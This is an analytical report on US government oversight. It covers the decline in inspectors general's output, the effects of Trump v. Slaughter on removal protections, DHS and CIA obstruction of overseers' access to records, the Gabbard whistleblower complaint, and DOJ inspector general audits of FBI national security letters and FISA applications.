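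### Fewer people and fewer reports

The Partnership's study is the best available measure of what happened to the inspectors' work. It compares the reports that inspectors in Cabinet departments must publish every six months with the same offices' averages for 2020–2024. From October 2025 to March 2026, the average office issued 15 percent fewer audit reports, which examine programs, and 25 percent fewer investigative reports, which examine people accused of misconduct. The study also uses data from the government's personnel agency, which show that the average office had 19 percent fewer staff by the end of May 2026 than in December 2024.

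The changes varied widely around the averages. The Education Department's inspector issued 66 percent fewer audits, while two departments' inspectors issued more than before. Investigations fell most in the inspectors' offices at Treasury, Education, and Housing and Urban Development, which had also lost the largest share of their staff. Each had lost at least a quarter of its people and issued less than half its usual number of investigative reports. Three offices are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because inspectors can choose not to open most investigations and cannot so easily skip the audits that the law requires.

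The study counts reports without judging their importance, so it gives a review of one clinic the same weight as a review of a national program. The Partnership sees little reason to think that inspectors are now writing fewer but more ambitious reports. That view is plausible but untested. The figures also leave out the CIA, which is not a Cabinet department, so they offer only indirect evidence of how the oversight of secret work is faring.

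A bigger difficulty is the government shutdown that began in October 2025 and lasted 43 days, nearly a quarter of the six months in which the Partnership counted reports. Some investigators work through shutdowns, but many auditors do not, so part of the fall in output may have nothing to do with pressure on inspectors. The Partnership discusses the shutdown as a cause of late reports but not of missing ones. The shutdown casts less doubt on the staffing figures, because employees who are sent home stay on the payroll records. However, the administration was cutting staff across the whole government at the time.

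The shutdown probably explains much of the lateness. Reports on the six months before it took an average of 106 days to reach the public, twice the usual 53, and the average for the next round returned to normal. The Department of Homeland Security was an exception. Its report took nine months, after three lapses in the inspector's funding, and the next had not appeared by mid-August 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell who is responsible for such a delay. The inspector has a month to give the report to the department's head, who then has 30 days to send it to Congress and another 60 to publish it.

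### What *Trump v. Slaughter* decided

The dismissals also raised the constitutional question of whether Congress may require the president to have a reason for removing an official. In March 2025, Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democrat from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC's statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and Trump did not allege any of these. The Supreme Court had upheld this restriction for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

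On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It reasoned that the Constitution grants "the executive Power" to one president, and that officials who use that power are the president's deputies, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The Court held that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies, so its commissioners serve only as long as the president wants them.

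PCLOB does none of those things, and the opinion can be read either way on whether the rule covers bodies that only investigate and report. It preserves one element of *Humphrey's Executor*, that an agency exercising "no part of the executive power" may fall outside the rule. In a passage that five of the six majority justices joined, it also cites an earlier case in which the Court treated powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as possibly only help for Congress. In December 2025 the D.C. Circuit had likewise suggested, according to the National Law Review, that removal protection might survive for agencies with "purely advisory functions."

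Elsewhere, though, the opinion describes investigative powers as quintessentially executive. Under the opinion, Congress may create independent agencies for its own purposes but "may not foist those agencies upon the President." PCLOB's statute puts the board inside the executive branch. Its members can answer that they examine the government, while executive power is clearest in enforcing the law against private parties. That argument is respectable, but they would also have to persuade a court that their statute limits removal at all, which the appeals court has already doubted.

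Inspectors general are in a weaker position. They can subpoena outsiders, and their investigators help put people in jail. The Partnership reports that four inspectors' offices accounted for 200 arrests and 189 convictions in half of 2024. A court would probably find that this work involves some executive power. No statute requires the president to have a reason that would satisfy a judge before removing an inspector general, so *Slaughter* does not directly strike down any part of the 1978 Act. But it makes it unlikely that Congress could strengthen their protection by allowing removal only for misconduct.

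### The case for presidential control

The argument for letting presidents dismiss overseers is better than critics of the 2025 dismissals tend to acknowledge. Voters can remove a president but not an inspector general or a board member. If the president can't remove the official either, a bad one may stay in office with nobody to answer for it. The Supreme Court adds that people should know whom to blame when power is used badly. It also quotes Elena Kagan, who dissented in *Slaughter* but had written as a scholar that insulating an agency from the president tends to give Congress more authority over it. On this view, an "independent" overseer answers to Congress instead of the president.

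Overseers can be bad. In 2024 a committee of the inspectors' own council found that Joseph Cuffari, the homeland security inspector general, had abused his authority, and it recommended action up to and including removal. Only the president could remove him, and Joe Biden did not. Cuffari also kept his post through the 2025 dismissals, although the department later blocked his access to records.

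Still, protected officials could be removed. The FTC's statute allowed dismissal for neglect or misconduct, so the dispute is over whether the president should need such a reason. Presidents can fairly object that proving neglect in court takes months, and that an official can be useless without being guilty of neglect or misconduct.

The Court's account of accountability is weakest when officials use power in secret. People cannot blame a president for a secret program they have never heard of, and they may learn of it only through an overseer. A president who can dismiss the overseer for finding the program can also prevent the blame. This is a good reason to treat overseers differently from regulators, though the Court may not accept it.

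### Remedies that remain

*Slaughter* leaves Congress more options than its broad language might suggest. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists several, including Senate confirmation, quorum rules and supermajority votes. The table adds the main safeguards for overseers. Its last column is a forecast where the Court has not ruled.

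| Safeguard | What it protects against | Does it survive *Slaughter*? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An auditor who works for the legislature | Dismissal and withheld money | Yes |
| Removal only for misconduct or neglect | Dismissal | Not for officials with executive power; unsettled for advisers |
| Advance notice and written reasons | Sudden or unexplained dismissal | Probably, but the waiting period is open to challenge |
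| A fixed term | An overseer who stays too long | Yes, but the president can end the term early |
| Senate confirmation and limits on stand-ins | Loyalists | Yes |
| A protected budget | Loss of staff and money | Yes; the case did not concern money |

The thirty-day notice rule may be less safe than it looks. Slaughter argued that Congress could reasonably allow the president to remove some officials only for certain causes and through certain processes, and the Court rejected this argument because it would place no real limit on Congress. A government lawyer could argue that a thirty-day wait is one of those processes. A duty to explain a removal to Congress afterwards would be easier to defend, because it would not keep anyone in office against the president's wishes.

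Fixed terms are the remedy most likely to disappoint. PCLOB's members had six-year terms, which did not protect them from removal. The Court notes in its opinion that James Madison proposed an official who would serve a term of years unless the president removed him sooner, and a fixed term now means roughly that for officials who use executive power. Fixed terms still help guard against capture, because someone must decide again who holds the post when each term ends.

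A quorum rule can let the president silence an oversight board by dismissing enough of its members. The Congressional Research Service notes that such rules can bar a commission from acting with too few members, which would give the Senate some control because it could refuse to confirm the president's nominees. That makes sense for a regulator, which can do no harm while it is unable to act, but an agency with something to hide benefits when its overseer is stalled. A better rule would let the remaining members finish open inquiries and publish the results under their own names.

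American overseers are now safest when they work for Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, is led by a comptroller general who serves a single fifteen-year term. Congress can remove the comptroller general for cause, but the president cannot do it alone. In exchange for this protection, the GAO may not execute the law, so it can audit and report but cannot order an agency to stop. The president also nominates the comptroller general, subject to the Senate's approval. In November 2026 the Senate committee responsible for government affairs listed a hearing on Trump's choice, Eric Ueland, in its *Nominations* (2026). Ueland had been a senior official at OMB, the office that withheld the inspectors' money. A president can therefore choose a legislative auditor without much difficulty, at least when the Senate is friendly, even though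 removing one is hard. Congress could change this by appointing the comptroller general itself.

Congress may also be able to protect some inspectors inside the executive branch. The Postal Service's governors, not the president, appoint its inspector general to a seven-year term and can remove that person only for cause. The Congressional Research Service points out that *Slaughter* did not settle whether a president can directly remove a lower-ranking official whom someone else appointed. Giving other inspectors the same arrangement therefore might not stop a president from removing them. An agency head who appoints the inspector may also want a friendly one.

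Staff may be safer than their chiefs because most are civil servants. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the administration cannot bypass civil service law merely by citing the president's constitutional powers (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). This is one trial judge's decision, and the Congressional Research Service warns that *Slaughter* may affect civil service protections too. If the ruling holds, deputies who can't easily be fired can keep investigations going after an inspector general leaves.

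Of the changes Congress could make without raising constitutional questions, protecting inspectors general's funding could do the most. Appropriating enough money is not sufficient. The Partnership notes that Congress has declined to cut inspectors' funding on average since 2024, yet their staffs shrank anyway. Removing OMB's role in apportioning their money would be more useful. Congress and the courts already apportion their own funds, and so does the US International Trade Commission, an independent agency that investigates imports. Congress could give the inspectors general and their council the same right, and require each office to report every quarter how many of its funded posts are empty.

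## Getting access to secret records

Agencies can refuse records even to an overseer whose post is secure. The GAO, whose head the president cannot remove alone, reviewed how six agencies had protected their data from DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Trump created in 2025. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that the GAO could not establish how far the team's access had reached, and that two of the agencies challenged its authority to investigate.

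To read a secret record, an overseer needs a legal right to it, a clearance, admission to any compartment it is in, and usually a login for the database that holds it. An agency can obstruct each of these separately, and the overseer then needs someone to appeal to. Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, met most of these obstacles within a year. In a letter of March 2, 2026, which Peters (2026) published, he told the leaders of three congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office, and attached a list of eleven refusals.

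### The legal right to look

The inspectors' 1978 charter entitles them to all their agency's records, but its original wording did not settle whether other laws could limit that access. In 2010 the FBI began withholding wiretap and grand jury material from the Justice Department's inspector general because other laws protected it. In 2015 the department's lawyers agreed that the bureau could withhold some of it. Congress responded in 2016 by providing that a law limits an inspector's access only if it expressly mentions inspectors general and expressly restricts what they may see.

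Such a law is one of the two grounds on which Homeland Security may refuse its inspector general. The other is the secretary's power, only in sensitive matters such as intelligence and counterterrorism, to withhold records from an inquiry or end it to protect classified information, national security or other important US interests. The secretary must give the inspector general written reasons, and the inspector general must then tell the president and Congress whether he agrees. The Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026) says he has 30 days to tell Congress, and that no homeland security secretary has ever used the power.

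Cuffari wrote that Kristi Noem, then the secretary, had not used this power for any of the eleven refusals, and that the department had cited no law limiting his access. If he is right, the refusals had no legal basis. Secretaries have an obvious reason not to use the power, because it means signing a refusal that Congress will read about. Officials who keep asking for more information can withhold the same records without anyone taking responsibility for a decision.

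### Clearances and compartments

Members of Congress may receive classified information by virtue of their office. Congressional staff, inspectors and outside auditors need clearances, which the executive issues. In 2006 the Justice Department's ethics office had to abandon an inquiry into the role of the department's lawyers in the NSA's warrantless surveillance because its investigators could not get clearances. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales told the Senate that President Bush had personally decided to deny them. The office reopened the inquiry in 2007, under a new attorney general, after its investigators received the clearances.

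Someone with a clearance must still be "read into" each compartment. The agency that owns the secrets approves the person, who then attends a briefing on the rules. At Homeland Security, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis normally gives the briefing, even when the secrets belong to another agency. Cuffari calls this a purely ministerial step, meaning the office has no discretion to refuse it.

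After a gunman tried to kill Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, opened a review of how the Secret Service handles intelligence about threats. An agency outside the department approved his access to a compartment of classified information relevant to the review, but from September 2025 the department's intelligence office declined to read him in. That November, another outside agency approved some of his staff for a compartment they needed for a criminal investigation, and the intelligence office refused to read them in too.

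The owners of the secrets were willing to share them, so it is hard to explain these refusals as protecting the secrets. The intelligence office also had a conflict of interest, because Cuffari was trying to audit the office's counterintelligence investigations. The office was only supposed to handle the paperwork, but it could in effect block the audit.

### The database login

The other nine refusals concern databases. The table gives all eleven.

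| What the inspector's office wanted | Its purpose | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcement Integrated Database, held by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Many audits, and choosing new ones | ICE revoked about ten years' access in November 2025, at the request of Customs and Border Protection (CBP) |
| Integrated Security Management System, on people eligible for classified information | Criminal investigations | The department revoked standing access in September 2025 |
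| BorderStat, CBP's data on border crossings | An audit | CBP refused direct access |
| TECS, CBP's border-screening data | An audit | CBP refused access |
| Unified Immigration Portal, on arrests, detentions and releases | Spotting new risks | CBP offered only predefined extracts |
| Secure Flight, held by the Transportation Security Administration | An audit | The agency supplied extracts that auditors could not validate |
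| ICE's Integrated Decision Support system | An audit | ICE refused access |
| CI2MS, a counterintelligence database | A criminal investigation | The intelligence office withheld access |
| CI2MS again | An audit of the intelligence office's own investigations | The intelligence office withheld access |
| A compartment owned by an outside agency | The review prompted by the Butler shooting | The intelligence office would not read staff in |
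| Another compartment owned by an outside agency | A criminal investigation | The intelligence office would not read staff in |

Cuffari considers the dispute over CI2MS the worst of these disputes. Another law enforcement agency had asked his office to join a criminal investigation with national security implications, and he requested access to the database in April 2025. In July the department promised access if the Director of National Intelligence authorized it. Cuffari obtained the authorization on September 5 but still did not get access. The department had also proposed conditions that would have required him to reveal details of the investigation to people who might be connected with its subjects.

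Losing standing access to the security database created a similar problem. An investigator with a login can look up an employee's file without telling anyone. If he has to request the file, whoever handles the request learns which employee he is interested in, and may know that employee.

### Why an extract cannot replace direct access

Agencies that refuse to give auditors a login often offer an extract instead, a copy of records that they choose. Auditors cannot tell from an extract what the agency left out.

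An agency might log 10,000 searches of a surveillance database but give auditors the records of only 9,000. The auditors check every record they receive and find that 90 searches, or 1 percent, were improper. If 20 percent of the missing 1,000 were also improper, there were another 200 improper searches, for a total of 290, or 2.9 percent of all searches. That is nearly three times the rate the auditors found, and they could not tell this from the records they were given.

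Checking the 9,000 searches more carefully would not help. If the auditors know that the full log has 10,000 entries, they can calculate that the true rate of improper searches is between 0.9 percent (if all the missing searches were proper) and 10.9 percent (if none were). If they don't know how many are missing, they can't set a useful upper limit.

A technician acting in good faith may leave out searches by contractors, or searches from an old system that stores its records differently, and those could easily be the ones with the most problems. Auditors with direct access can count the records, look for gaps in the numbering and draw their own sample, although they still won't see searches that nobody logged. They can also notice patterns they didn't know to ask about, which Cuffari says CBP's predefined extracts prevented.

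Giving auditors extracts exposes fewer private files than giving them direct access, which matters when a database covers millions of travelers. For a narrow question, it may be enough for an auditor to watch the agency's technician run the query. For broader work, a read-only login that records everything the auditors open would protect privacy nearly as well as extracts and let the auditors check that nothing is missing.

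### The department's reply

Cuffari wrote to Noem on December 19, 2025, asking her to restore access. James Percival, the department's general counsel, answered six weeks later that Cuffari would first have to justify his requests under "six distinct variables." Cuffari points out that the variables do not come from the Inspector General Act. Percival also suggested that Cuffari's office was inclined to go on "fishing expeditions" and wanted unlimited, real-time access to every system, which Cuffari denies.

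Noem defended the department before a House committee on March 4. She said Cuffari could have anything he wanted if he provided a "scoping memo," and that every inspector general gives one to every agency. Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general of the Interior Department, replied that inspectors give notice of audits and evaluations but that he had never heard of one giving notice of an investigation (QOSHE, *Noem denies blocking investigations, as inspector general says he's been 'systematically obstructed'*, 2026, a repost of an article in The Hill). Cuffari's office says it already sends a written notice of the subject, scope and objective at the start of every audit.

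The department's best argument is about classified databases. Much of the information in them belongs to other agencies, so it is reasonable to ask an auditor which compartment he needs and roughly why. But the argument is weak where the agency that owns the information had already approved the request. It also doesn't cover border-crossing statistics or an immigration database that the inspector's office had used for ten years.

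The department itself said that without a scoping memo "we cannot give him access," so the disagreement is mostly about whether it may impose that condition. The main facts therefore don't depend on the word of Cuffari, who is not an ideal witness because his fellow inspectors found in 2024 that he had abused his authority.

### Where to appeal

If an agency refuses to give an inspector general records, the inspector general must first appeal to the head of that agency and can then tell Congress. Inspectors general can subpoena private companies but not federal agencies, so the outcome depends on whether legislators care enough to act.

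Members of Congress are more likely to act on a detailed complaint. In 2022, after news broke that the Secret Service had deleted text messages from around January 6, 2021, Democrats criticized Cuffari for not warning them sooner. The Intercept (2022) found that his office had disclosed access problems in two routine reports to Congress, but only in general terms. The 2026 letter gives dates, names the databases and identifies the offices that refused, which makes it much harder to overlook.

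Percival had tried to discourage such a letter by warning that telling Congress of obstruction would be "bad faith and bordering on a material misrepresentation," according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters Announces Investigation of Potential Obstruction of DHS Inspector General's Oversight*. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, called this a threat and opened an inquiry. As a member of the minority, he could assign only his own party's staff to it and could not issue subpoenas.

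Trump removed Noem later that month, largely over her handling of contracts. *DHS internal watchdog launches investigation into handling of contracts under Noem, Lewandowski* (Alvarez, Cohen and Williams) reports that her successor, Markwayne Mullin, promised to do "everything required of me by law." The promise does little to resolve the dispute, since the two sides disagree about what the law requires. It is unclear whether the department has restored the logins. By April a funding lapse had forced Cuffari to pause about 85 percent of his audits and reviews anyway, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). In February he had announced eight reviews of the department, including one of its biometric systems.

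The GAO has the legal power to sue for records, but a court may refuse to hear the case. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of the task force that drew up the administration's energy policy. The judge dismissed the case because the GAO's head, the comptroller general, had suffered no personal injury, and the GAO did not appeal. A legislature that wants its auditor to get records should therefore give the auditor a right to sue that courts will accept, or name a judge who can hear access disputes quickly and in private.

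### The Senate committee in the CIA's reading room

The Senate Intelligence Committee had more power than Cuffari when it investigated the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects, and it obtained far more records. But it worked in a building the CIA controlled, which gave the agency several ways to interfere.

The inquiry grew out of a December 2007 report in the *New York Times* that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, offered the committee written cables about the sessions instead. Two staff members spent many months reading them and found the treatment far harsher than the CIA had described. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation.

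Committees usually have documents sent to their own secure offices. Leon Panetta, who had succeeded Hayden, instead offered a room in a CIA facility in northern Virginia. The CIA agreed to provide a computer network with a separate drive for the committee's work, which no one at the CIA except its technical staff could enter. It also hired contractors to read every document before the committee saw it. The committee's staff eventually received more than six million pages without an index, so they asked for a search tool.

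Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, told the Senate in March 2014 that the CIA had removed about 870 documents or pages from the network in February 2010 and about 50 more that May. By her account, CIA officials first denied removing them, then blamed contractors, and then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. Committee staff noticed only because they had already seen some of the missing documents.

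In 2010 the search tool also turned up drafts of what became known as the Panetta Review, the CIA's own summary of the documents it was handing over. Feinstein said the drafts acknowledged serious wrongdoing, including on points the CIA later disputed in its official response to the committee. Her staff blacked out sensitive details in a printed portion and took it to the Senate for safekeeping. The CIA regarded the drafts as privileged and said the staff should have let it review anything they took.

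CIA employees searched the committee's drive to find out how the staff had obtained the drafts. The agency's acting general counsel reported the staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime, although he had been a lawyer for the unit that ran the interrogation program and the committee's report named him more than 1,600 times. When Feinstein made the search public, John Brennan, by then the CIA's director, said the idea that the agency had hacked the Senate's computers was beyond reason.

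The CIA's inspector general found in July 2014 that five employees (two lawyers and three technical staff) had improperly gained access to the committee's drive or arranged for others to do so. Some had also read the staff's emails. The criminal referral rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologized, but a review board he appointed recommended no discipline, in part because the two sides had never clearly agreed on who could do what on the network. That excuse is generous to the CIA, but the rules were in fact unclear. Before a committee accepts an agency's computers, it should get signed rules on who may enter its files. It should also keep its own list of every document it receives.

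The White House also withheld about 9,400 documents while it considered a claim of executive privilege, a president's right to keep certain communications confidential. The committee asked for them several times and got no answer. But it knew how many were missing and could give the number in its report, so readers could allow for the gap.

The committee approved the report, which runs to more than 6,700 pages, in December 2012 by nine votes to six. The public has seen only the summary and findings, about 500 pages, which the committee released in December 2014 after months of argument over redactions. The agency objected even to pseudonyms for its officers, and most of the pseudonyms were blacked out, so readers often can't tell whether the same person was responsible for several episodes.

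The missing pages matter because critics disputed the summary's fairness. The CIA and the committee's Republicans said that committee staff had chosen evidence selectively and had interviewed none of the officers involved. The Democrats replied that a criminal investigation had made interviews impractical and that they had used transcripts of earlier ones. The full report describes the detention of each of the 119 known prisoners, so it would help readers judge whether the summary's examples are typical. In 2015 the committee's new Republican chairman, Richard Burr, asked the executive branch to return its copies. A federal appeals court ruled the following year that the report belongs to Congress, so the public cannot obtain it through freedom of information requests.

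### The Gang of Eight

Some secrets reach only eight members of Congress: the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. The law allows the president to limit notice of a covert action to this group in extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests. Since 2010 the president has had to give written reasons for doing so and give the rest of the two committees a general description of the action. Administrations also brief only this group on other very sensitive intelligence, a practice the covert action law doesn't mention.

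Members usually attend these briefings without staff and may not discuss what they learn with colleagues. In July 2003, after a briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Cheney by hand that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program because he could not consult staff or a lawyer. He kept a sealed copy of the letter to prove that he had objected. The surveillance continued, and the administration could later say truthfully that it had briefed congressional leaders.

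### The complaint about the Director of National Intelligence

In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, the official who coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies. The employee alleged that someone had restricted a highly classified report for political purposes, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department. Bertrand (2026) recounts the complaint's history in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, based on a letter to Congress from Christopher Fox, the intelligence community's inspector general.

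Fox's predecessor, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an "urgent concern" if true. In June she found that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. By law, the employee could still take the complaint to the intelligence committees, but only after the director, who was the subject of the complaint, gave instructions on how to do so securely.

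The employee asked for those instructions on June 6, 2025, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Intent to Contact Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2026), a letter from the employee's lawyers. The inspector general's office repeated the request at least once a month. The committees did not know about the complaint until the employee's lawyer Andrew Bakaj wrote to them in November, according to Newser's *After 8 Months, Complaint About Gabbard Still Sits in Safe*. Gabbard gave final approval on January 30, 2026, and the Gang of Eight got access the following week, more than eight months after the employee filed the complaint.

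Couriers hand-delivered the complaint against Gabbard for "read and return" viewing, with no notes allowed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'*. The copy was heavily redacted. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the redactions made the allegations hard to evaluate, Newsday reported.

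Fox attributed the delay to the government shutdown, staff turnover and the legal complexity of the allegations, according to The Independent. Gabbard said she had thought the matter closed in June and that her acting general counsel had never told her the instructions were outstanding. *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (Klepper, 2026) reported that her press secretary denied any delay.

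These explanations account for only part of the eight months. The 43-day shutdown began almost four months after the employee's request. Turnover might explain one lost message, but not why officials failed to act on monthly reminders. The classification problem was probably real, since Fox called the intelligence report the most sensitive his office had ever received in such a complaint. Still, the employee had asked how to contact the committees, and officials could have answered by offering a secure room and a date.

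Fox respected Johnson's decision and sent the complaint on, although he had been an aide in Gabbard's office and wrote that he would probably not have classed the complaint as urgent himself. Both facts would ordinarily be reasons to doubt him, but his letter is also the main evidence that Gabbard's office had received repeated reminders.

The eight then asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint. Gabbard's office replied that it could not provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege." In a February 24 letter (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, called the privilege claim unprecedented for such a report. They asked whether the president had made the claim himself and, if not, who had. The privilege normally protects discussions among a president and senior advisers. Press reports said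 the intelligence concerned Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, who held no senior post in the administration, but Warner and Himes could not confirm this without the intelligence report.

The privilege claim may have covered only "portions" of the intelligence, according to The Daily Beast's *Gabbard Uses Trumpy Privilege to Block Whistleblower Intel From Democrats*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. If so, the office could have shown the eight the rest. Gabbard had said earlier in February that the inspector general had shared the "referenced intelligence" with them. That is hard to reconcile with Warner and Himes's letter unless she meant a redacted version.

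The Republicans who chaired the two committees backed Gabbard, so neither committee was likely to force the issue. On February 9, Gabbard's general counsel had warned the employee's lawyer, Bakaj, that he or the employee could face criminal charges if they revealed classified material in a briefing to Congress. Two weeks later, the employee still had no instructions.

Gabbard has since left the post, and Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Himes is due to chair the House committee, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Plan Probe Into Trump-Era Pressure on U.S. Intelligence Agencies* (2026). As chair, he will be much better placed to demand the report. Congress could also change the procedure so that when a complaint concerns the director, the inspector general gives the instructions by a fixed deadline.

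## Testing what the agency says about itself

An overseer that has the records still has to find out whether they support the agency's account. Briefings, interviews and compliance rates all come from the people under review, so the overseer has to test them by picking particular records and checking those records against a rule.

The rule must be specific enough that an auditor can tell from the records whether it was broken. The FBI requires its agents to keep a document supporting every factual statement in a wiretap application, and an auditor can check that line by line, but nobody can audit whether an application is "fair." The auditor should choose the files, preferably without warning, because an agent who knows which file the auditor will open can fix it first. For each statement, the auditor finds the supporting document and reads it, rather than asking the agent whether it exists.

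Then the auditor has to work out why the errors happened. Training may help if agents misunderstood the rule, but not if supervisors are signing forms without reading them. A year or two later, the auditor should come back and test new records, because the agency's own progress report also needs checking.

The inspector general of the Department of Justice (DOJ) has done most of this twice, in reviews of the FBI's national security letters and of its wiretap applications.

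### National security letters

A national security letter is a demand for customer records that the FBI can send to a phone company, internet provider, bank or credit bureau without a judge's approval. In 2001 the Patriot Act let the FBI seek records about people who were not suspects, if the records were relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. It also let the heads of all 56 field offices sign the letters. The FBI made about 8,500 requests in 2000 and about 56,000 in 2004 (one letter can contain several requests). In 2006 Congress ordered the inspector general to examine how the bureau used the letters from 2003 through 2005.

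In *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Requests*, Glenn Fine (2007), then the inspector general, described the work to the House Judiciary Committee. His staff interviewed more than 100 people and visited four of the eight field offices that made the most requests. They read 77 case files there, some of which filled 20 or 30 boxes, and checked the 293 letters in them against the statutes, the attorney general's guidelines and the FBI's own policies. They found 22 possible violations that the FBI had neither identified nor reported. The entire FBI had identified only 26 itself in the three years under review. In one of the 22, the bureau had demanded a full credit report in a counterintelligence case, which the law did not allow.

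Fine's staff chose the files by judgment, not at random, and from busy offices, so the 22 violations don't give a rate for the whole bureau. Fine saw no reason to think the four offices were unusual, but that is weaker than evidence that they were typical. The sample still refutes the idea that the FBI was catching its own violations. If self-reporting had worked, the staff should have found few violations the bureau didn't already know about, whichever files they opened.

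They tested the FBI's totals in the same way. The case files contained about 17 percent more letters and 22 percent more requests than the FBI's tracking database recorded for those files. The department used that database to tell Congress how often the FBI used the letters, so the numbers Congress received were too low.

The worst finding was that a headquarters unit had obtained phone records with more than 700 "exigent letters" instead of national security letters. In these letters, the unit typically told the phone company that the FBI had already asked prosecutors for subpoenas, when it had not. Some of the letters did not concern emergencies.

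Fine found no sign that agents had deliberately sought records they knew they were not allowed to have. He blamed carelessness, confusion, poor training and weak supervision. Some of the FBI's field-office lawyers were also reluctant to question a request, because they reported to the managers who had approved the investigation. No judge saw the letters before they went out, so those lawyers were about the nearest thing to an independent check.

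The FBI accepted all of Fine's recommendations. It began building a new tracking database and had its own inspectors audit a sample of national security letters from every field office. As Congress had required, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General then tested these changes and reported the results in *A Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2008). Its staff went to three field offices, re-examined case files that the FBI's inspectors had already reviewed, and compared the two sets of findings. This is the best way to check an internal audit, and few overseers do it. Fine concluded that the bureau had made significant progress but that some measures were not yet fully in use or tested, according to 6abc's *Audit finds more FBI privacy abuses*.

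The FBI has been slow to apply the lesson about self-reporting to other areas. GAO (2026) found that the bureau still relies on staff to report their own breaches of the rules for "assessments," inquiries that agents can open without evidence of a crime. The FBI noted that self-reporting probably undercounts the breaches, but it had not examined whether other tools could find them.

### From one wiretap case to 29

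To wiretap an American as a suspected foreign agent, the FBI applies to the surveillance court, which hears only from the government. In 2000 the court complained about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded with the "Woods Procedures," which require an agent to keep a "Woods file" with a document for every factual statement in the application. A supervisor then signs a form confirming that the file supports every statement.

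In December 2019 the inspector general identified 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, according to WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications*. Because such a politically charged case might not have been typical, the inspector general immediately began an audit to find out whether the errors were more widespread (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2021).

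The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gives the full results. Auditors visited eight field offices and chose 29 applications, again by judgment, from the 3,399 that concerned Americans over five years. The FBI could not find the original Woods files for four of them and did not know whether three of those files had ever existed. The auditors found problems in all of the other 25, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in one. At that stage, a problem meant only that the file contradicted a statement in the application or did not clearly support it, and the auditors had not judged whether the statement mattered.

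The surveillance court ordered the department to find out, and the department eventually reported 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. It classed four as material, meaning relevant to whether the court should approve the wiretap, but maintained that none had undermined the court's decisions. In another 209 places, the Woods file lacked adequate support for a statement, but the FBI found support elsewhere.

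In one of the four material errors, an application said that the target had expressed support for an organization, but the agent left out evidence that the target had said so to provoke the police. Most of the other 205 errors were less serious, and 80 of them were wrong dates or typing mistakes. But the department also classed as non-material a statement that a target had just returned from a country of counterintelligence concern, when the file showed a country on a different continent. The court might well have approved that wiretap anyway. Still, the department's National Security Division both files the applications and decides whether an error in them is material, so it was judging its own work.

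The FBI preferred to count errors per factual statement. In a public statement about the first 14 applications, it stressed that reviewers had flagged only 64 of about 2,651 factual statements, or 2.4 percent. Counted by application, 93 percent of the inspector general's sample contained an error. The two figures are compatible because an average application contained about 190 factual statements, so even a low error rate per statement will leave few applications without errors. The rate per application is more useful to the court because a judge has to approve or refuse a whole application.

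The auditors' early findings also prompted the FBI to look for the Woods files behind more than 7,000 applications. At least 183 were missing or incomplete. The bureau told the court that it had accounted for all of them, but it counted files that field offices had just rebuilt and did not tell the court how many those were. The true number may be higher than 183, which is about one file in 38, whereas the auditors had found one in seven missing from their own sample. The two groups of applications are not identical and the sample was not random, but the inspector general also regarded the count as a minimum.

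Many errors got past the judges, who saw the applications but not the Woods files. They also got past the supervisors who signed the forms, and in most cases the signature was the only sign that a supervisor had read anything. FBI lawyers and the National Security Division also checked some applications after the court had approved them. The auditors read 34 of the reports from these checks, which listed about 390 problems, none classed as material. These reviewers missed the pattern in the errors. The FBI's lawyers did not formally send their results to the National Security Division, and nobody at FBI headquarters examined them for trends. The division's own reports on trends took between 11 months and two years to appear and did not explain why the errors kept happening.

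The National Security Division also used to tell the FBI in advance which applications it would check, and FBI policy advised supervisors to recheck the Woods file before the review. Reviewers still found errors, so the supervisors had either skipped this step or done it badly.

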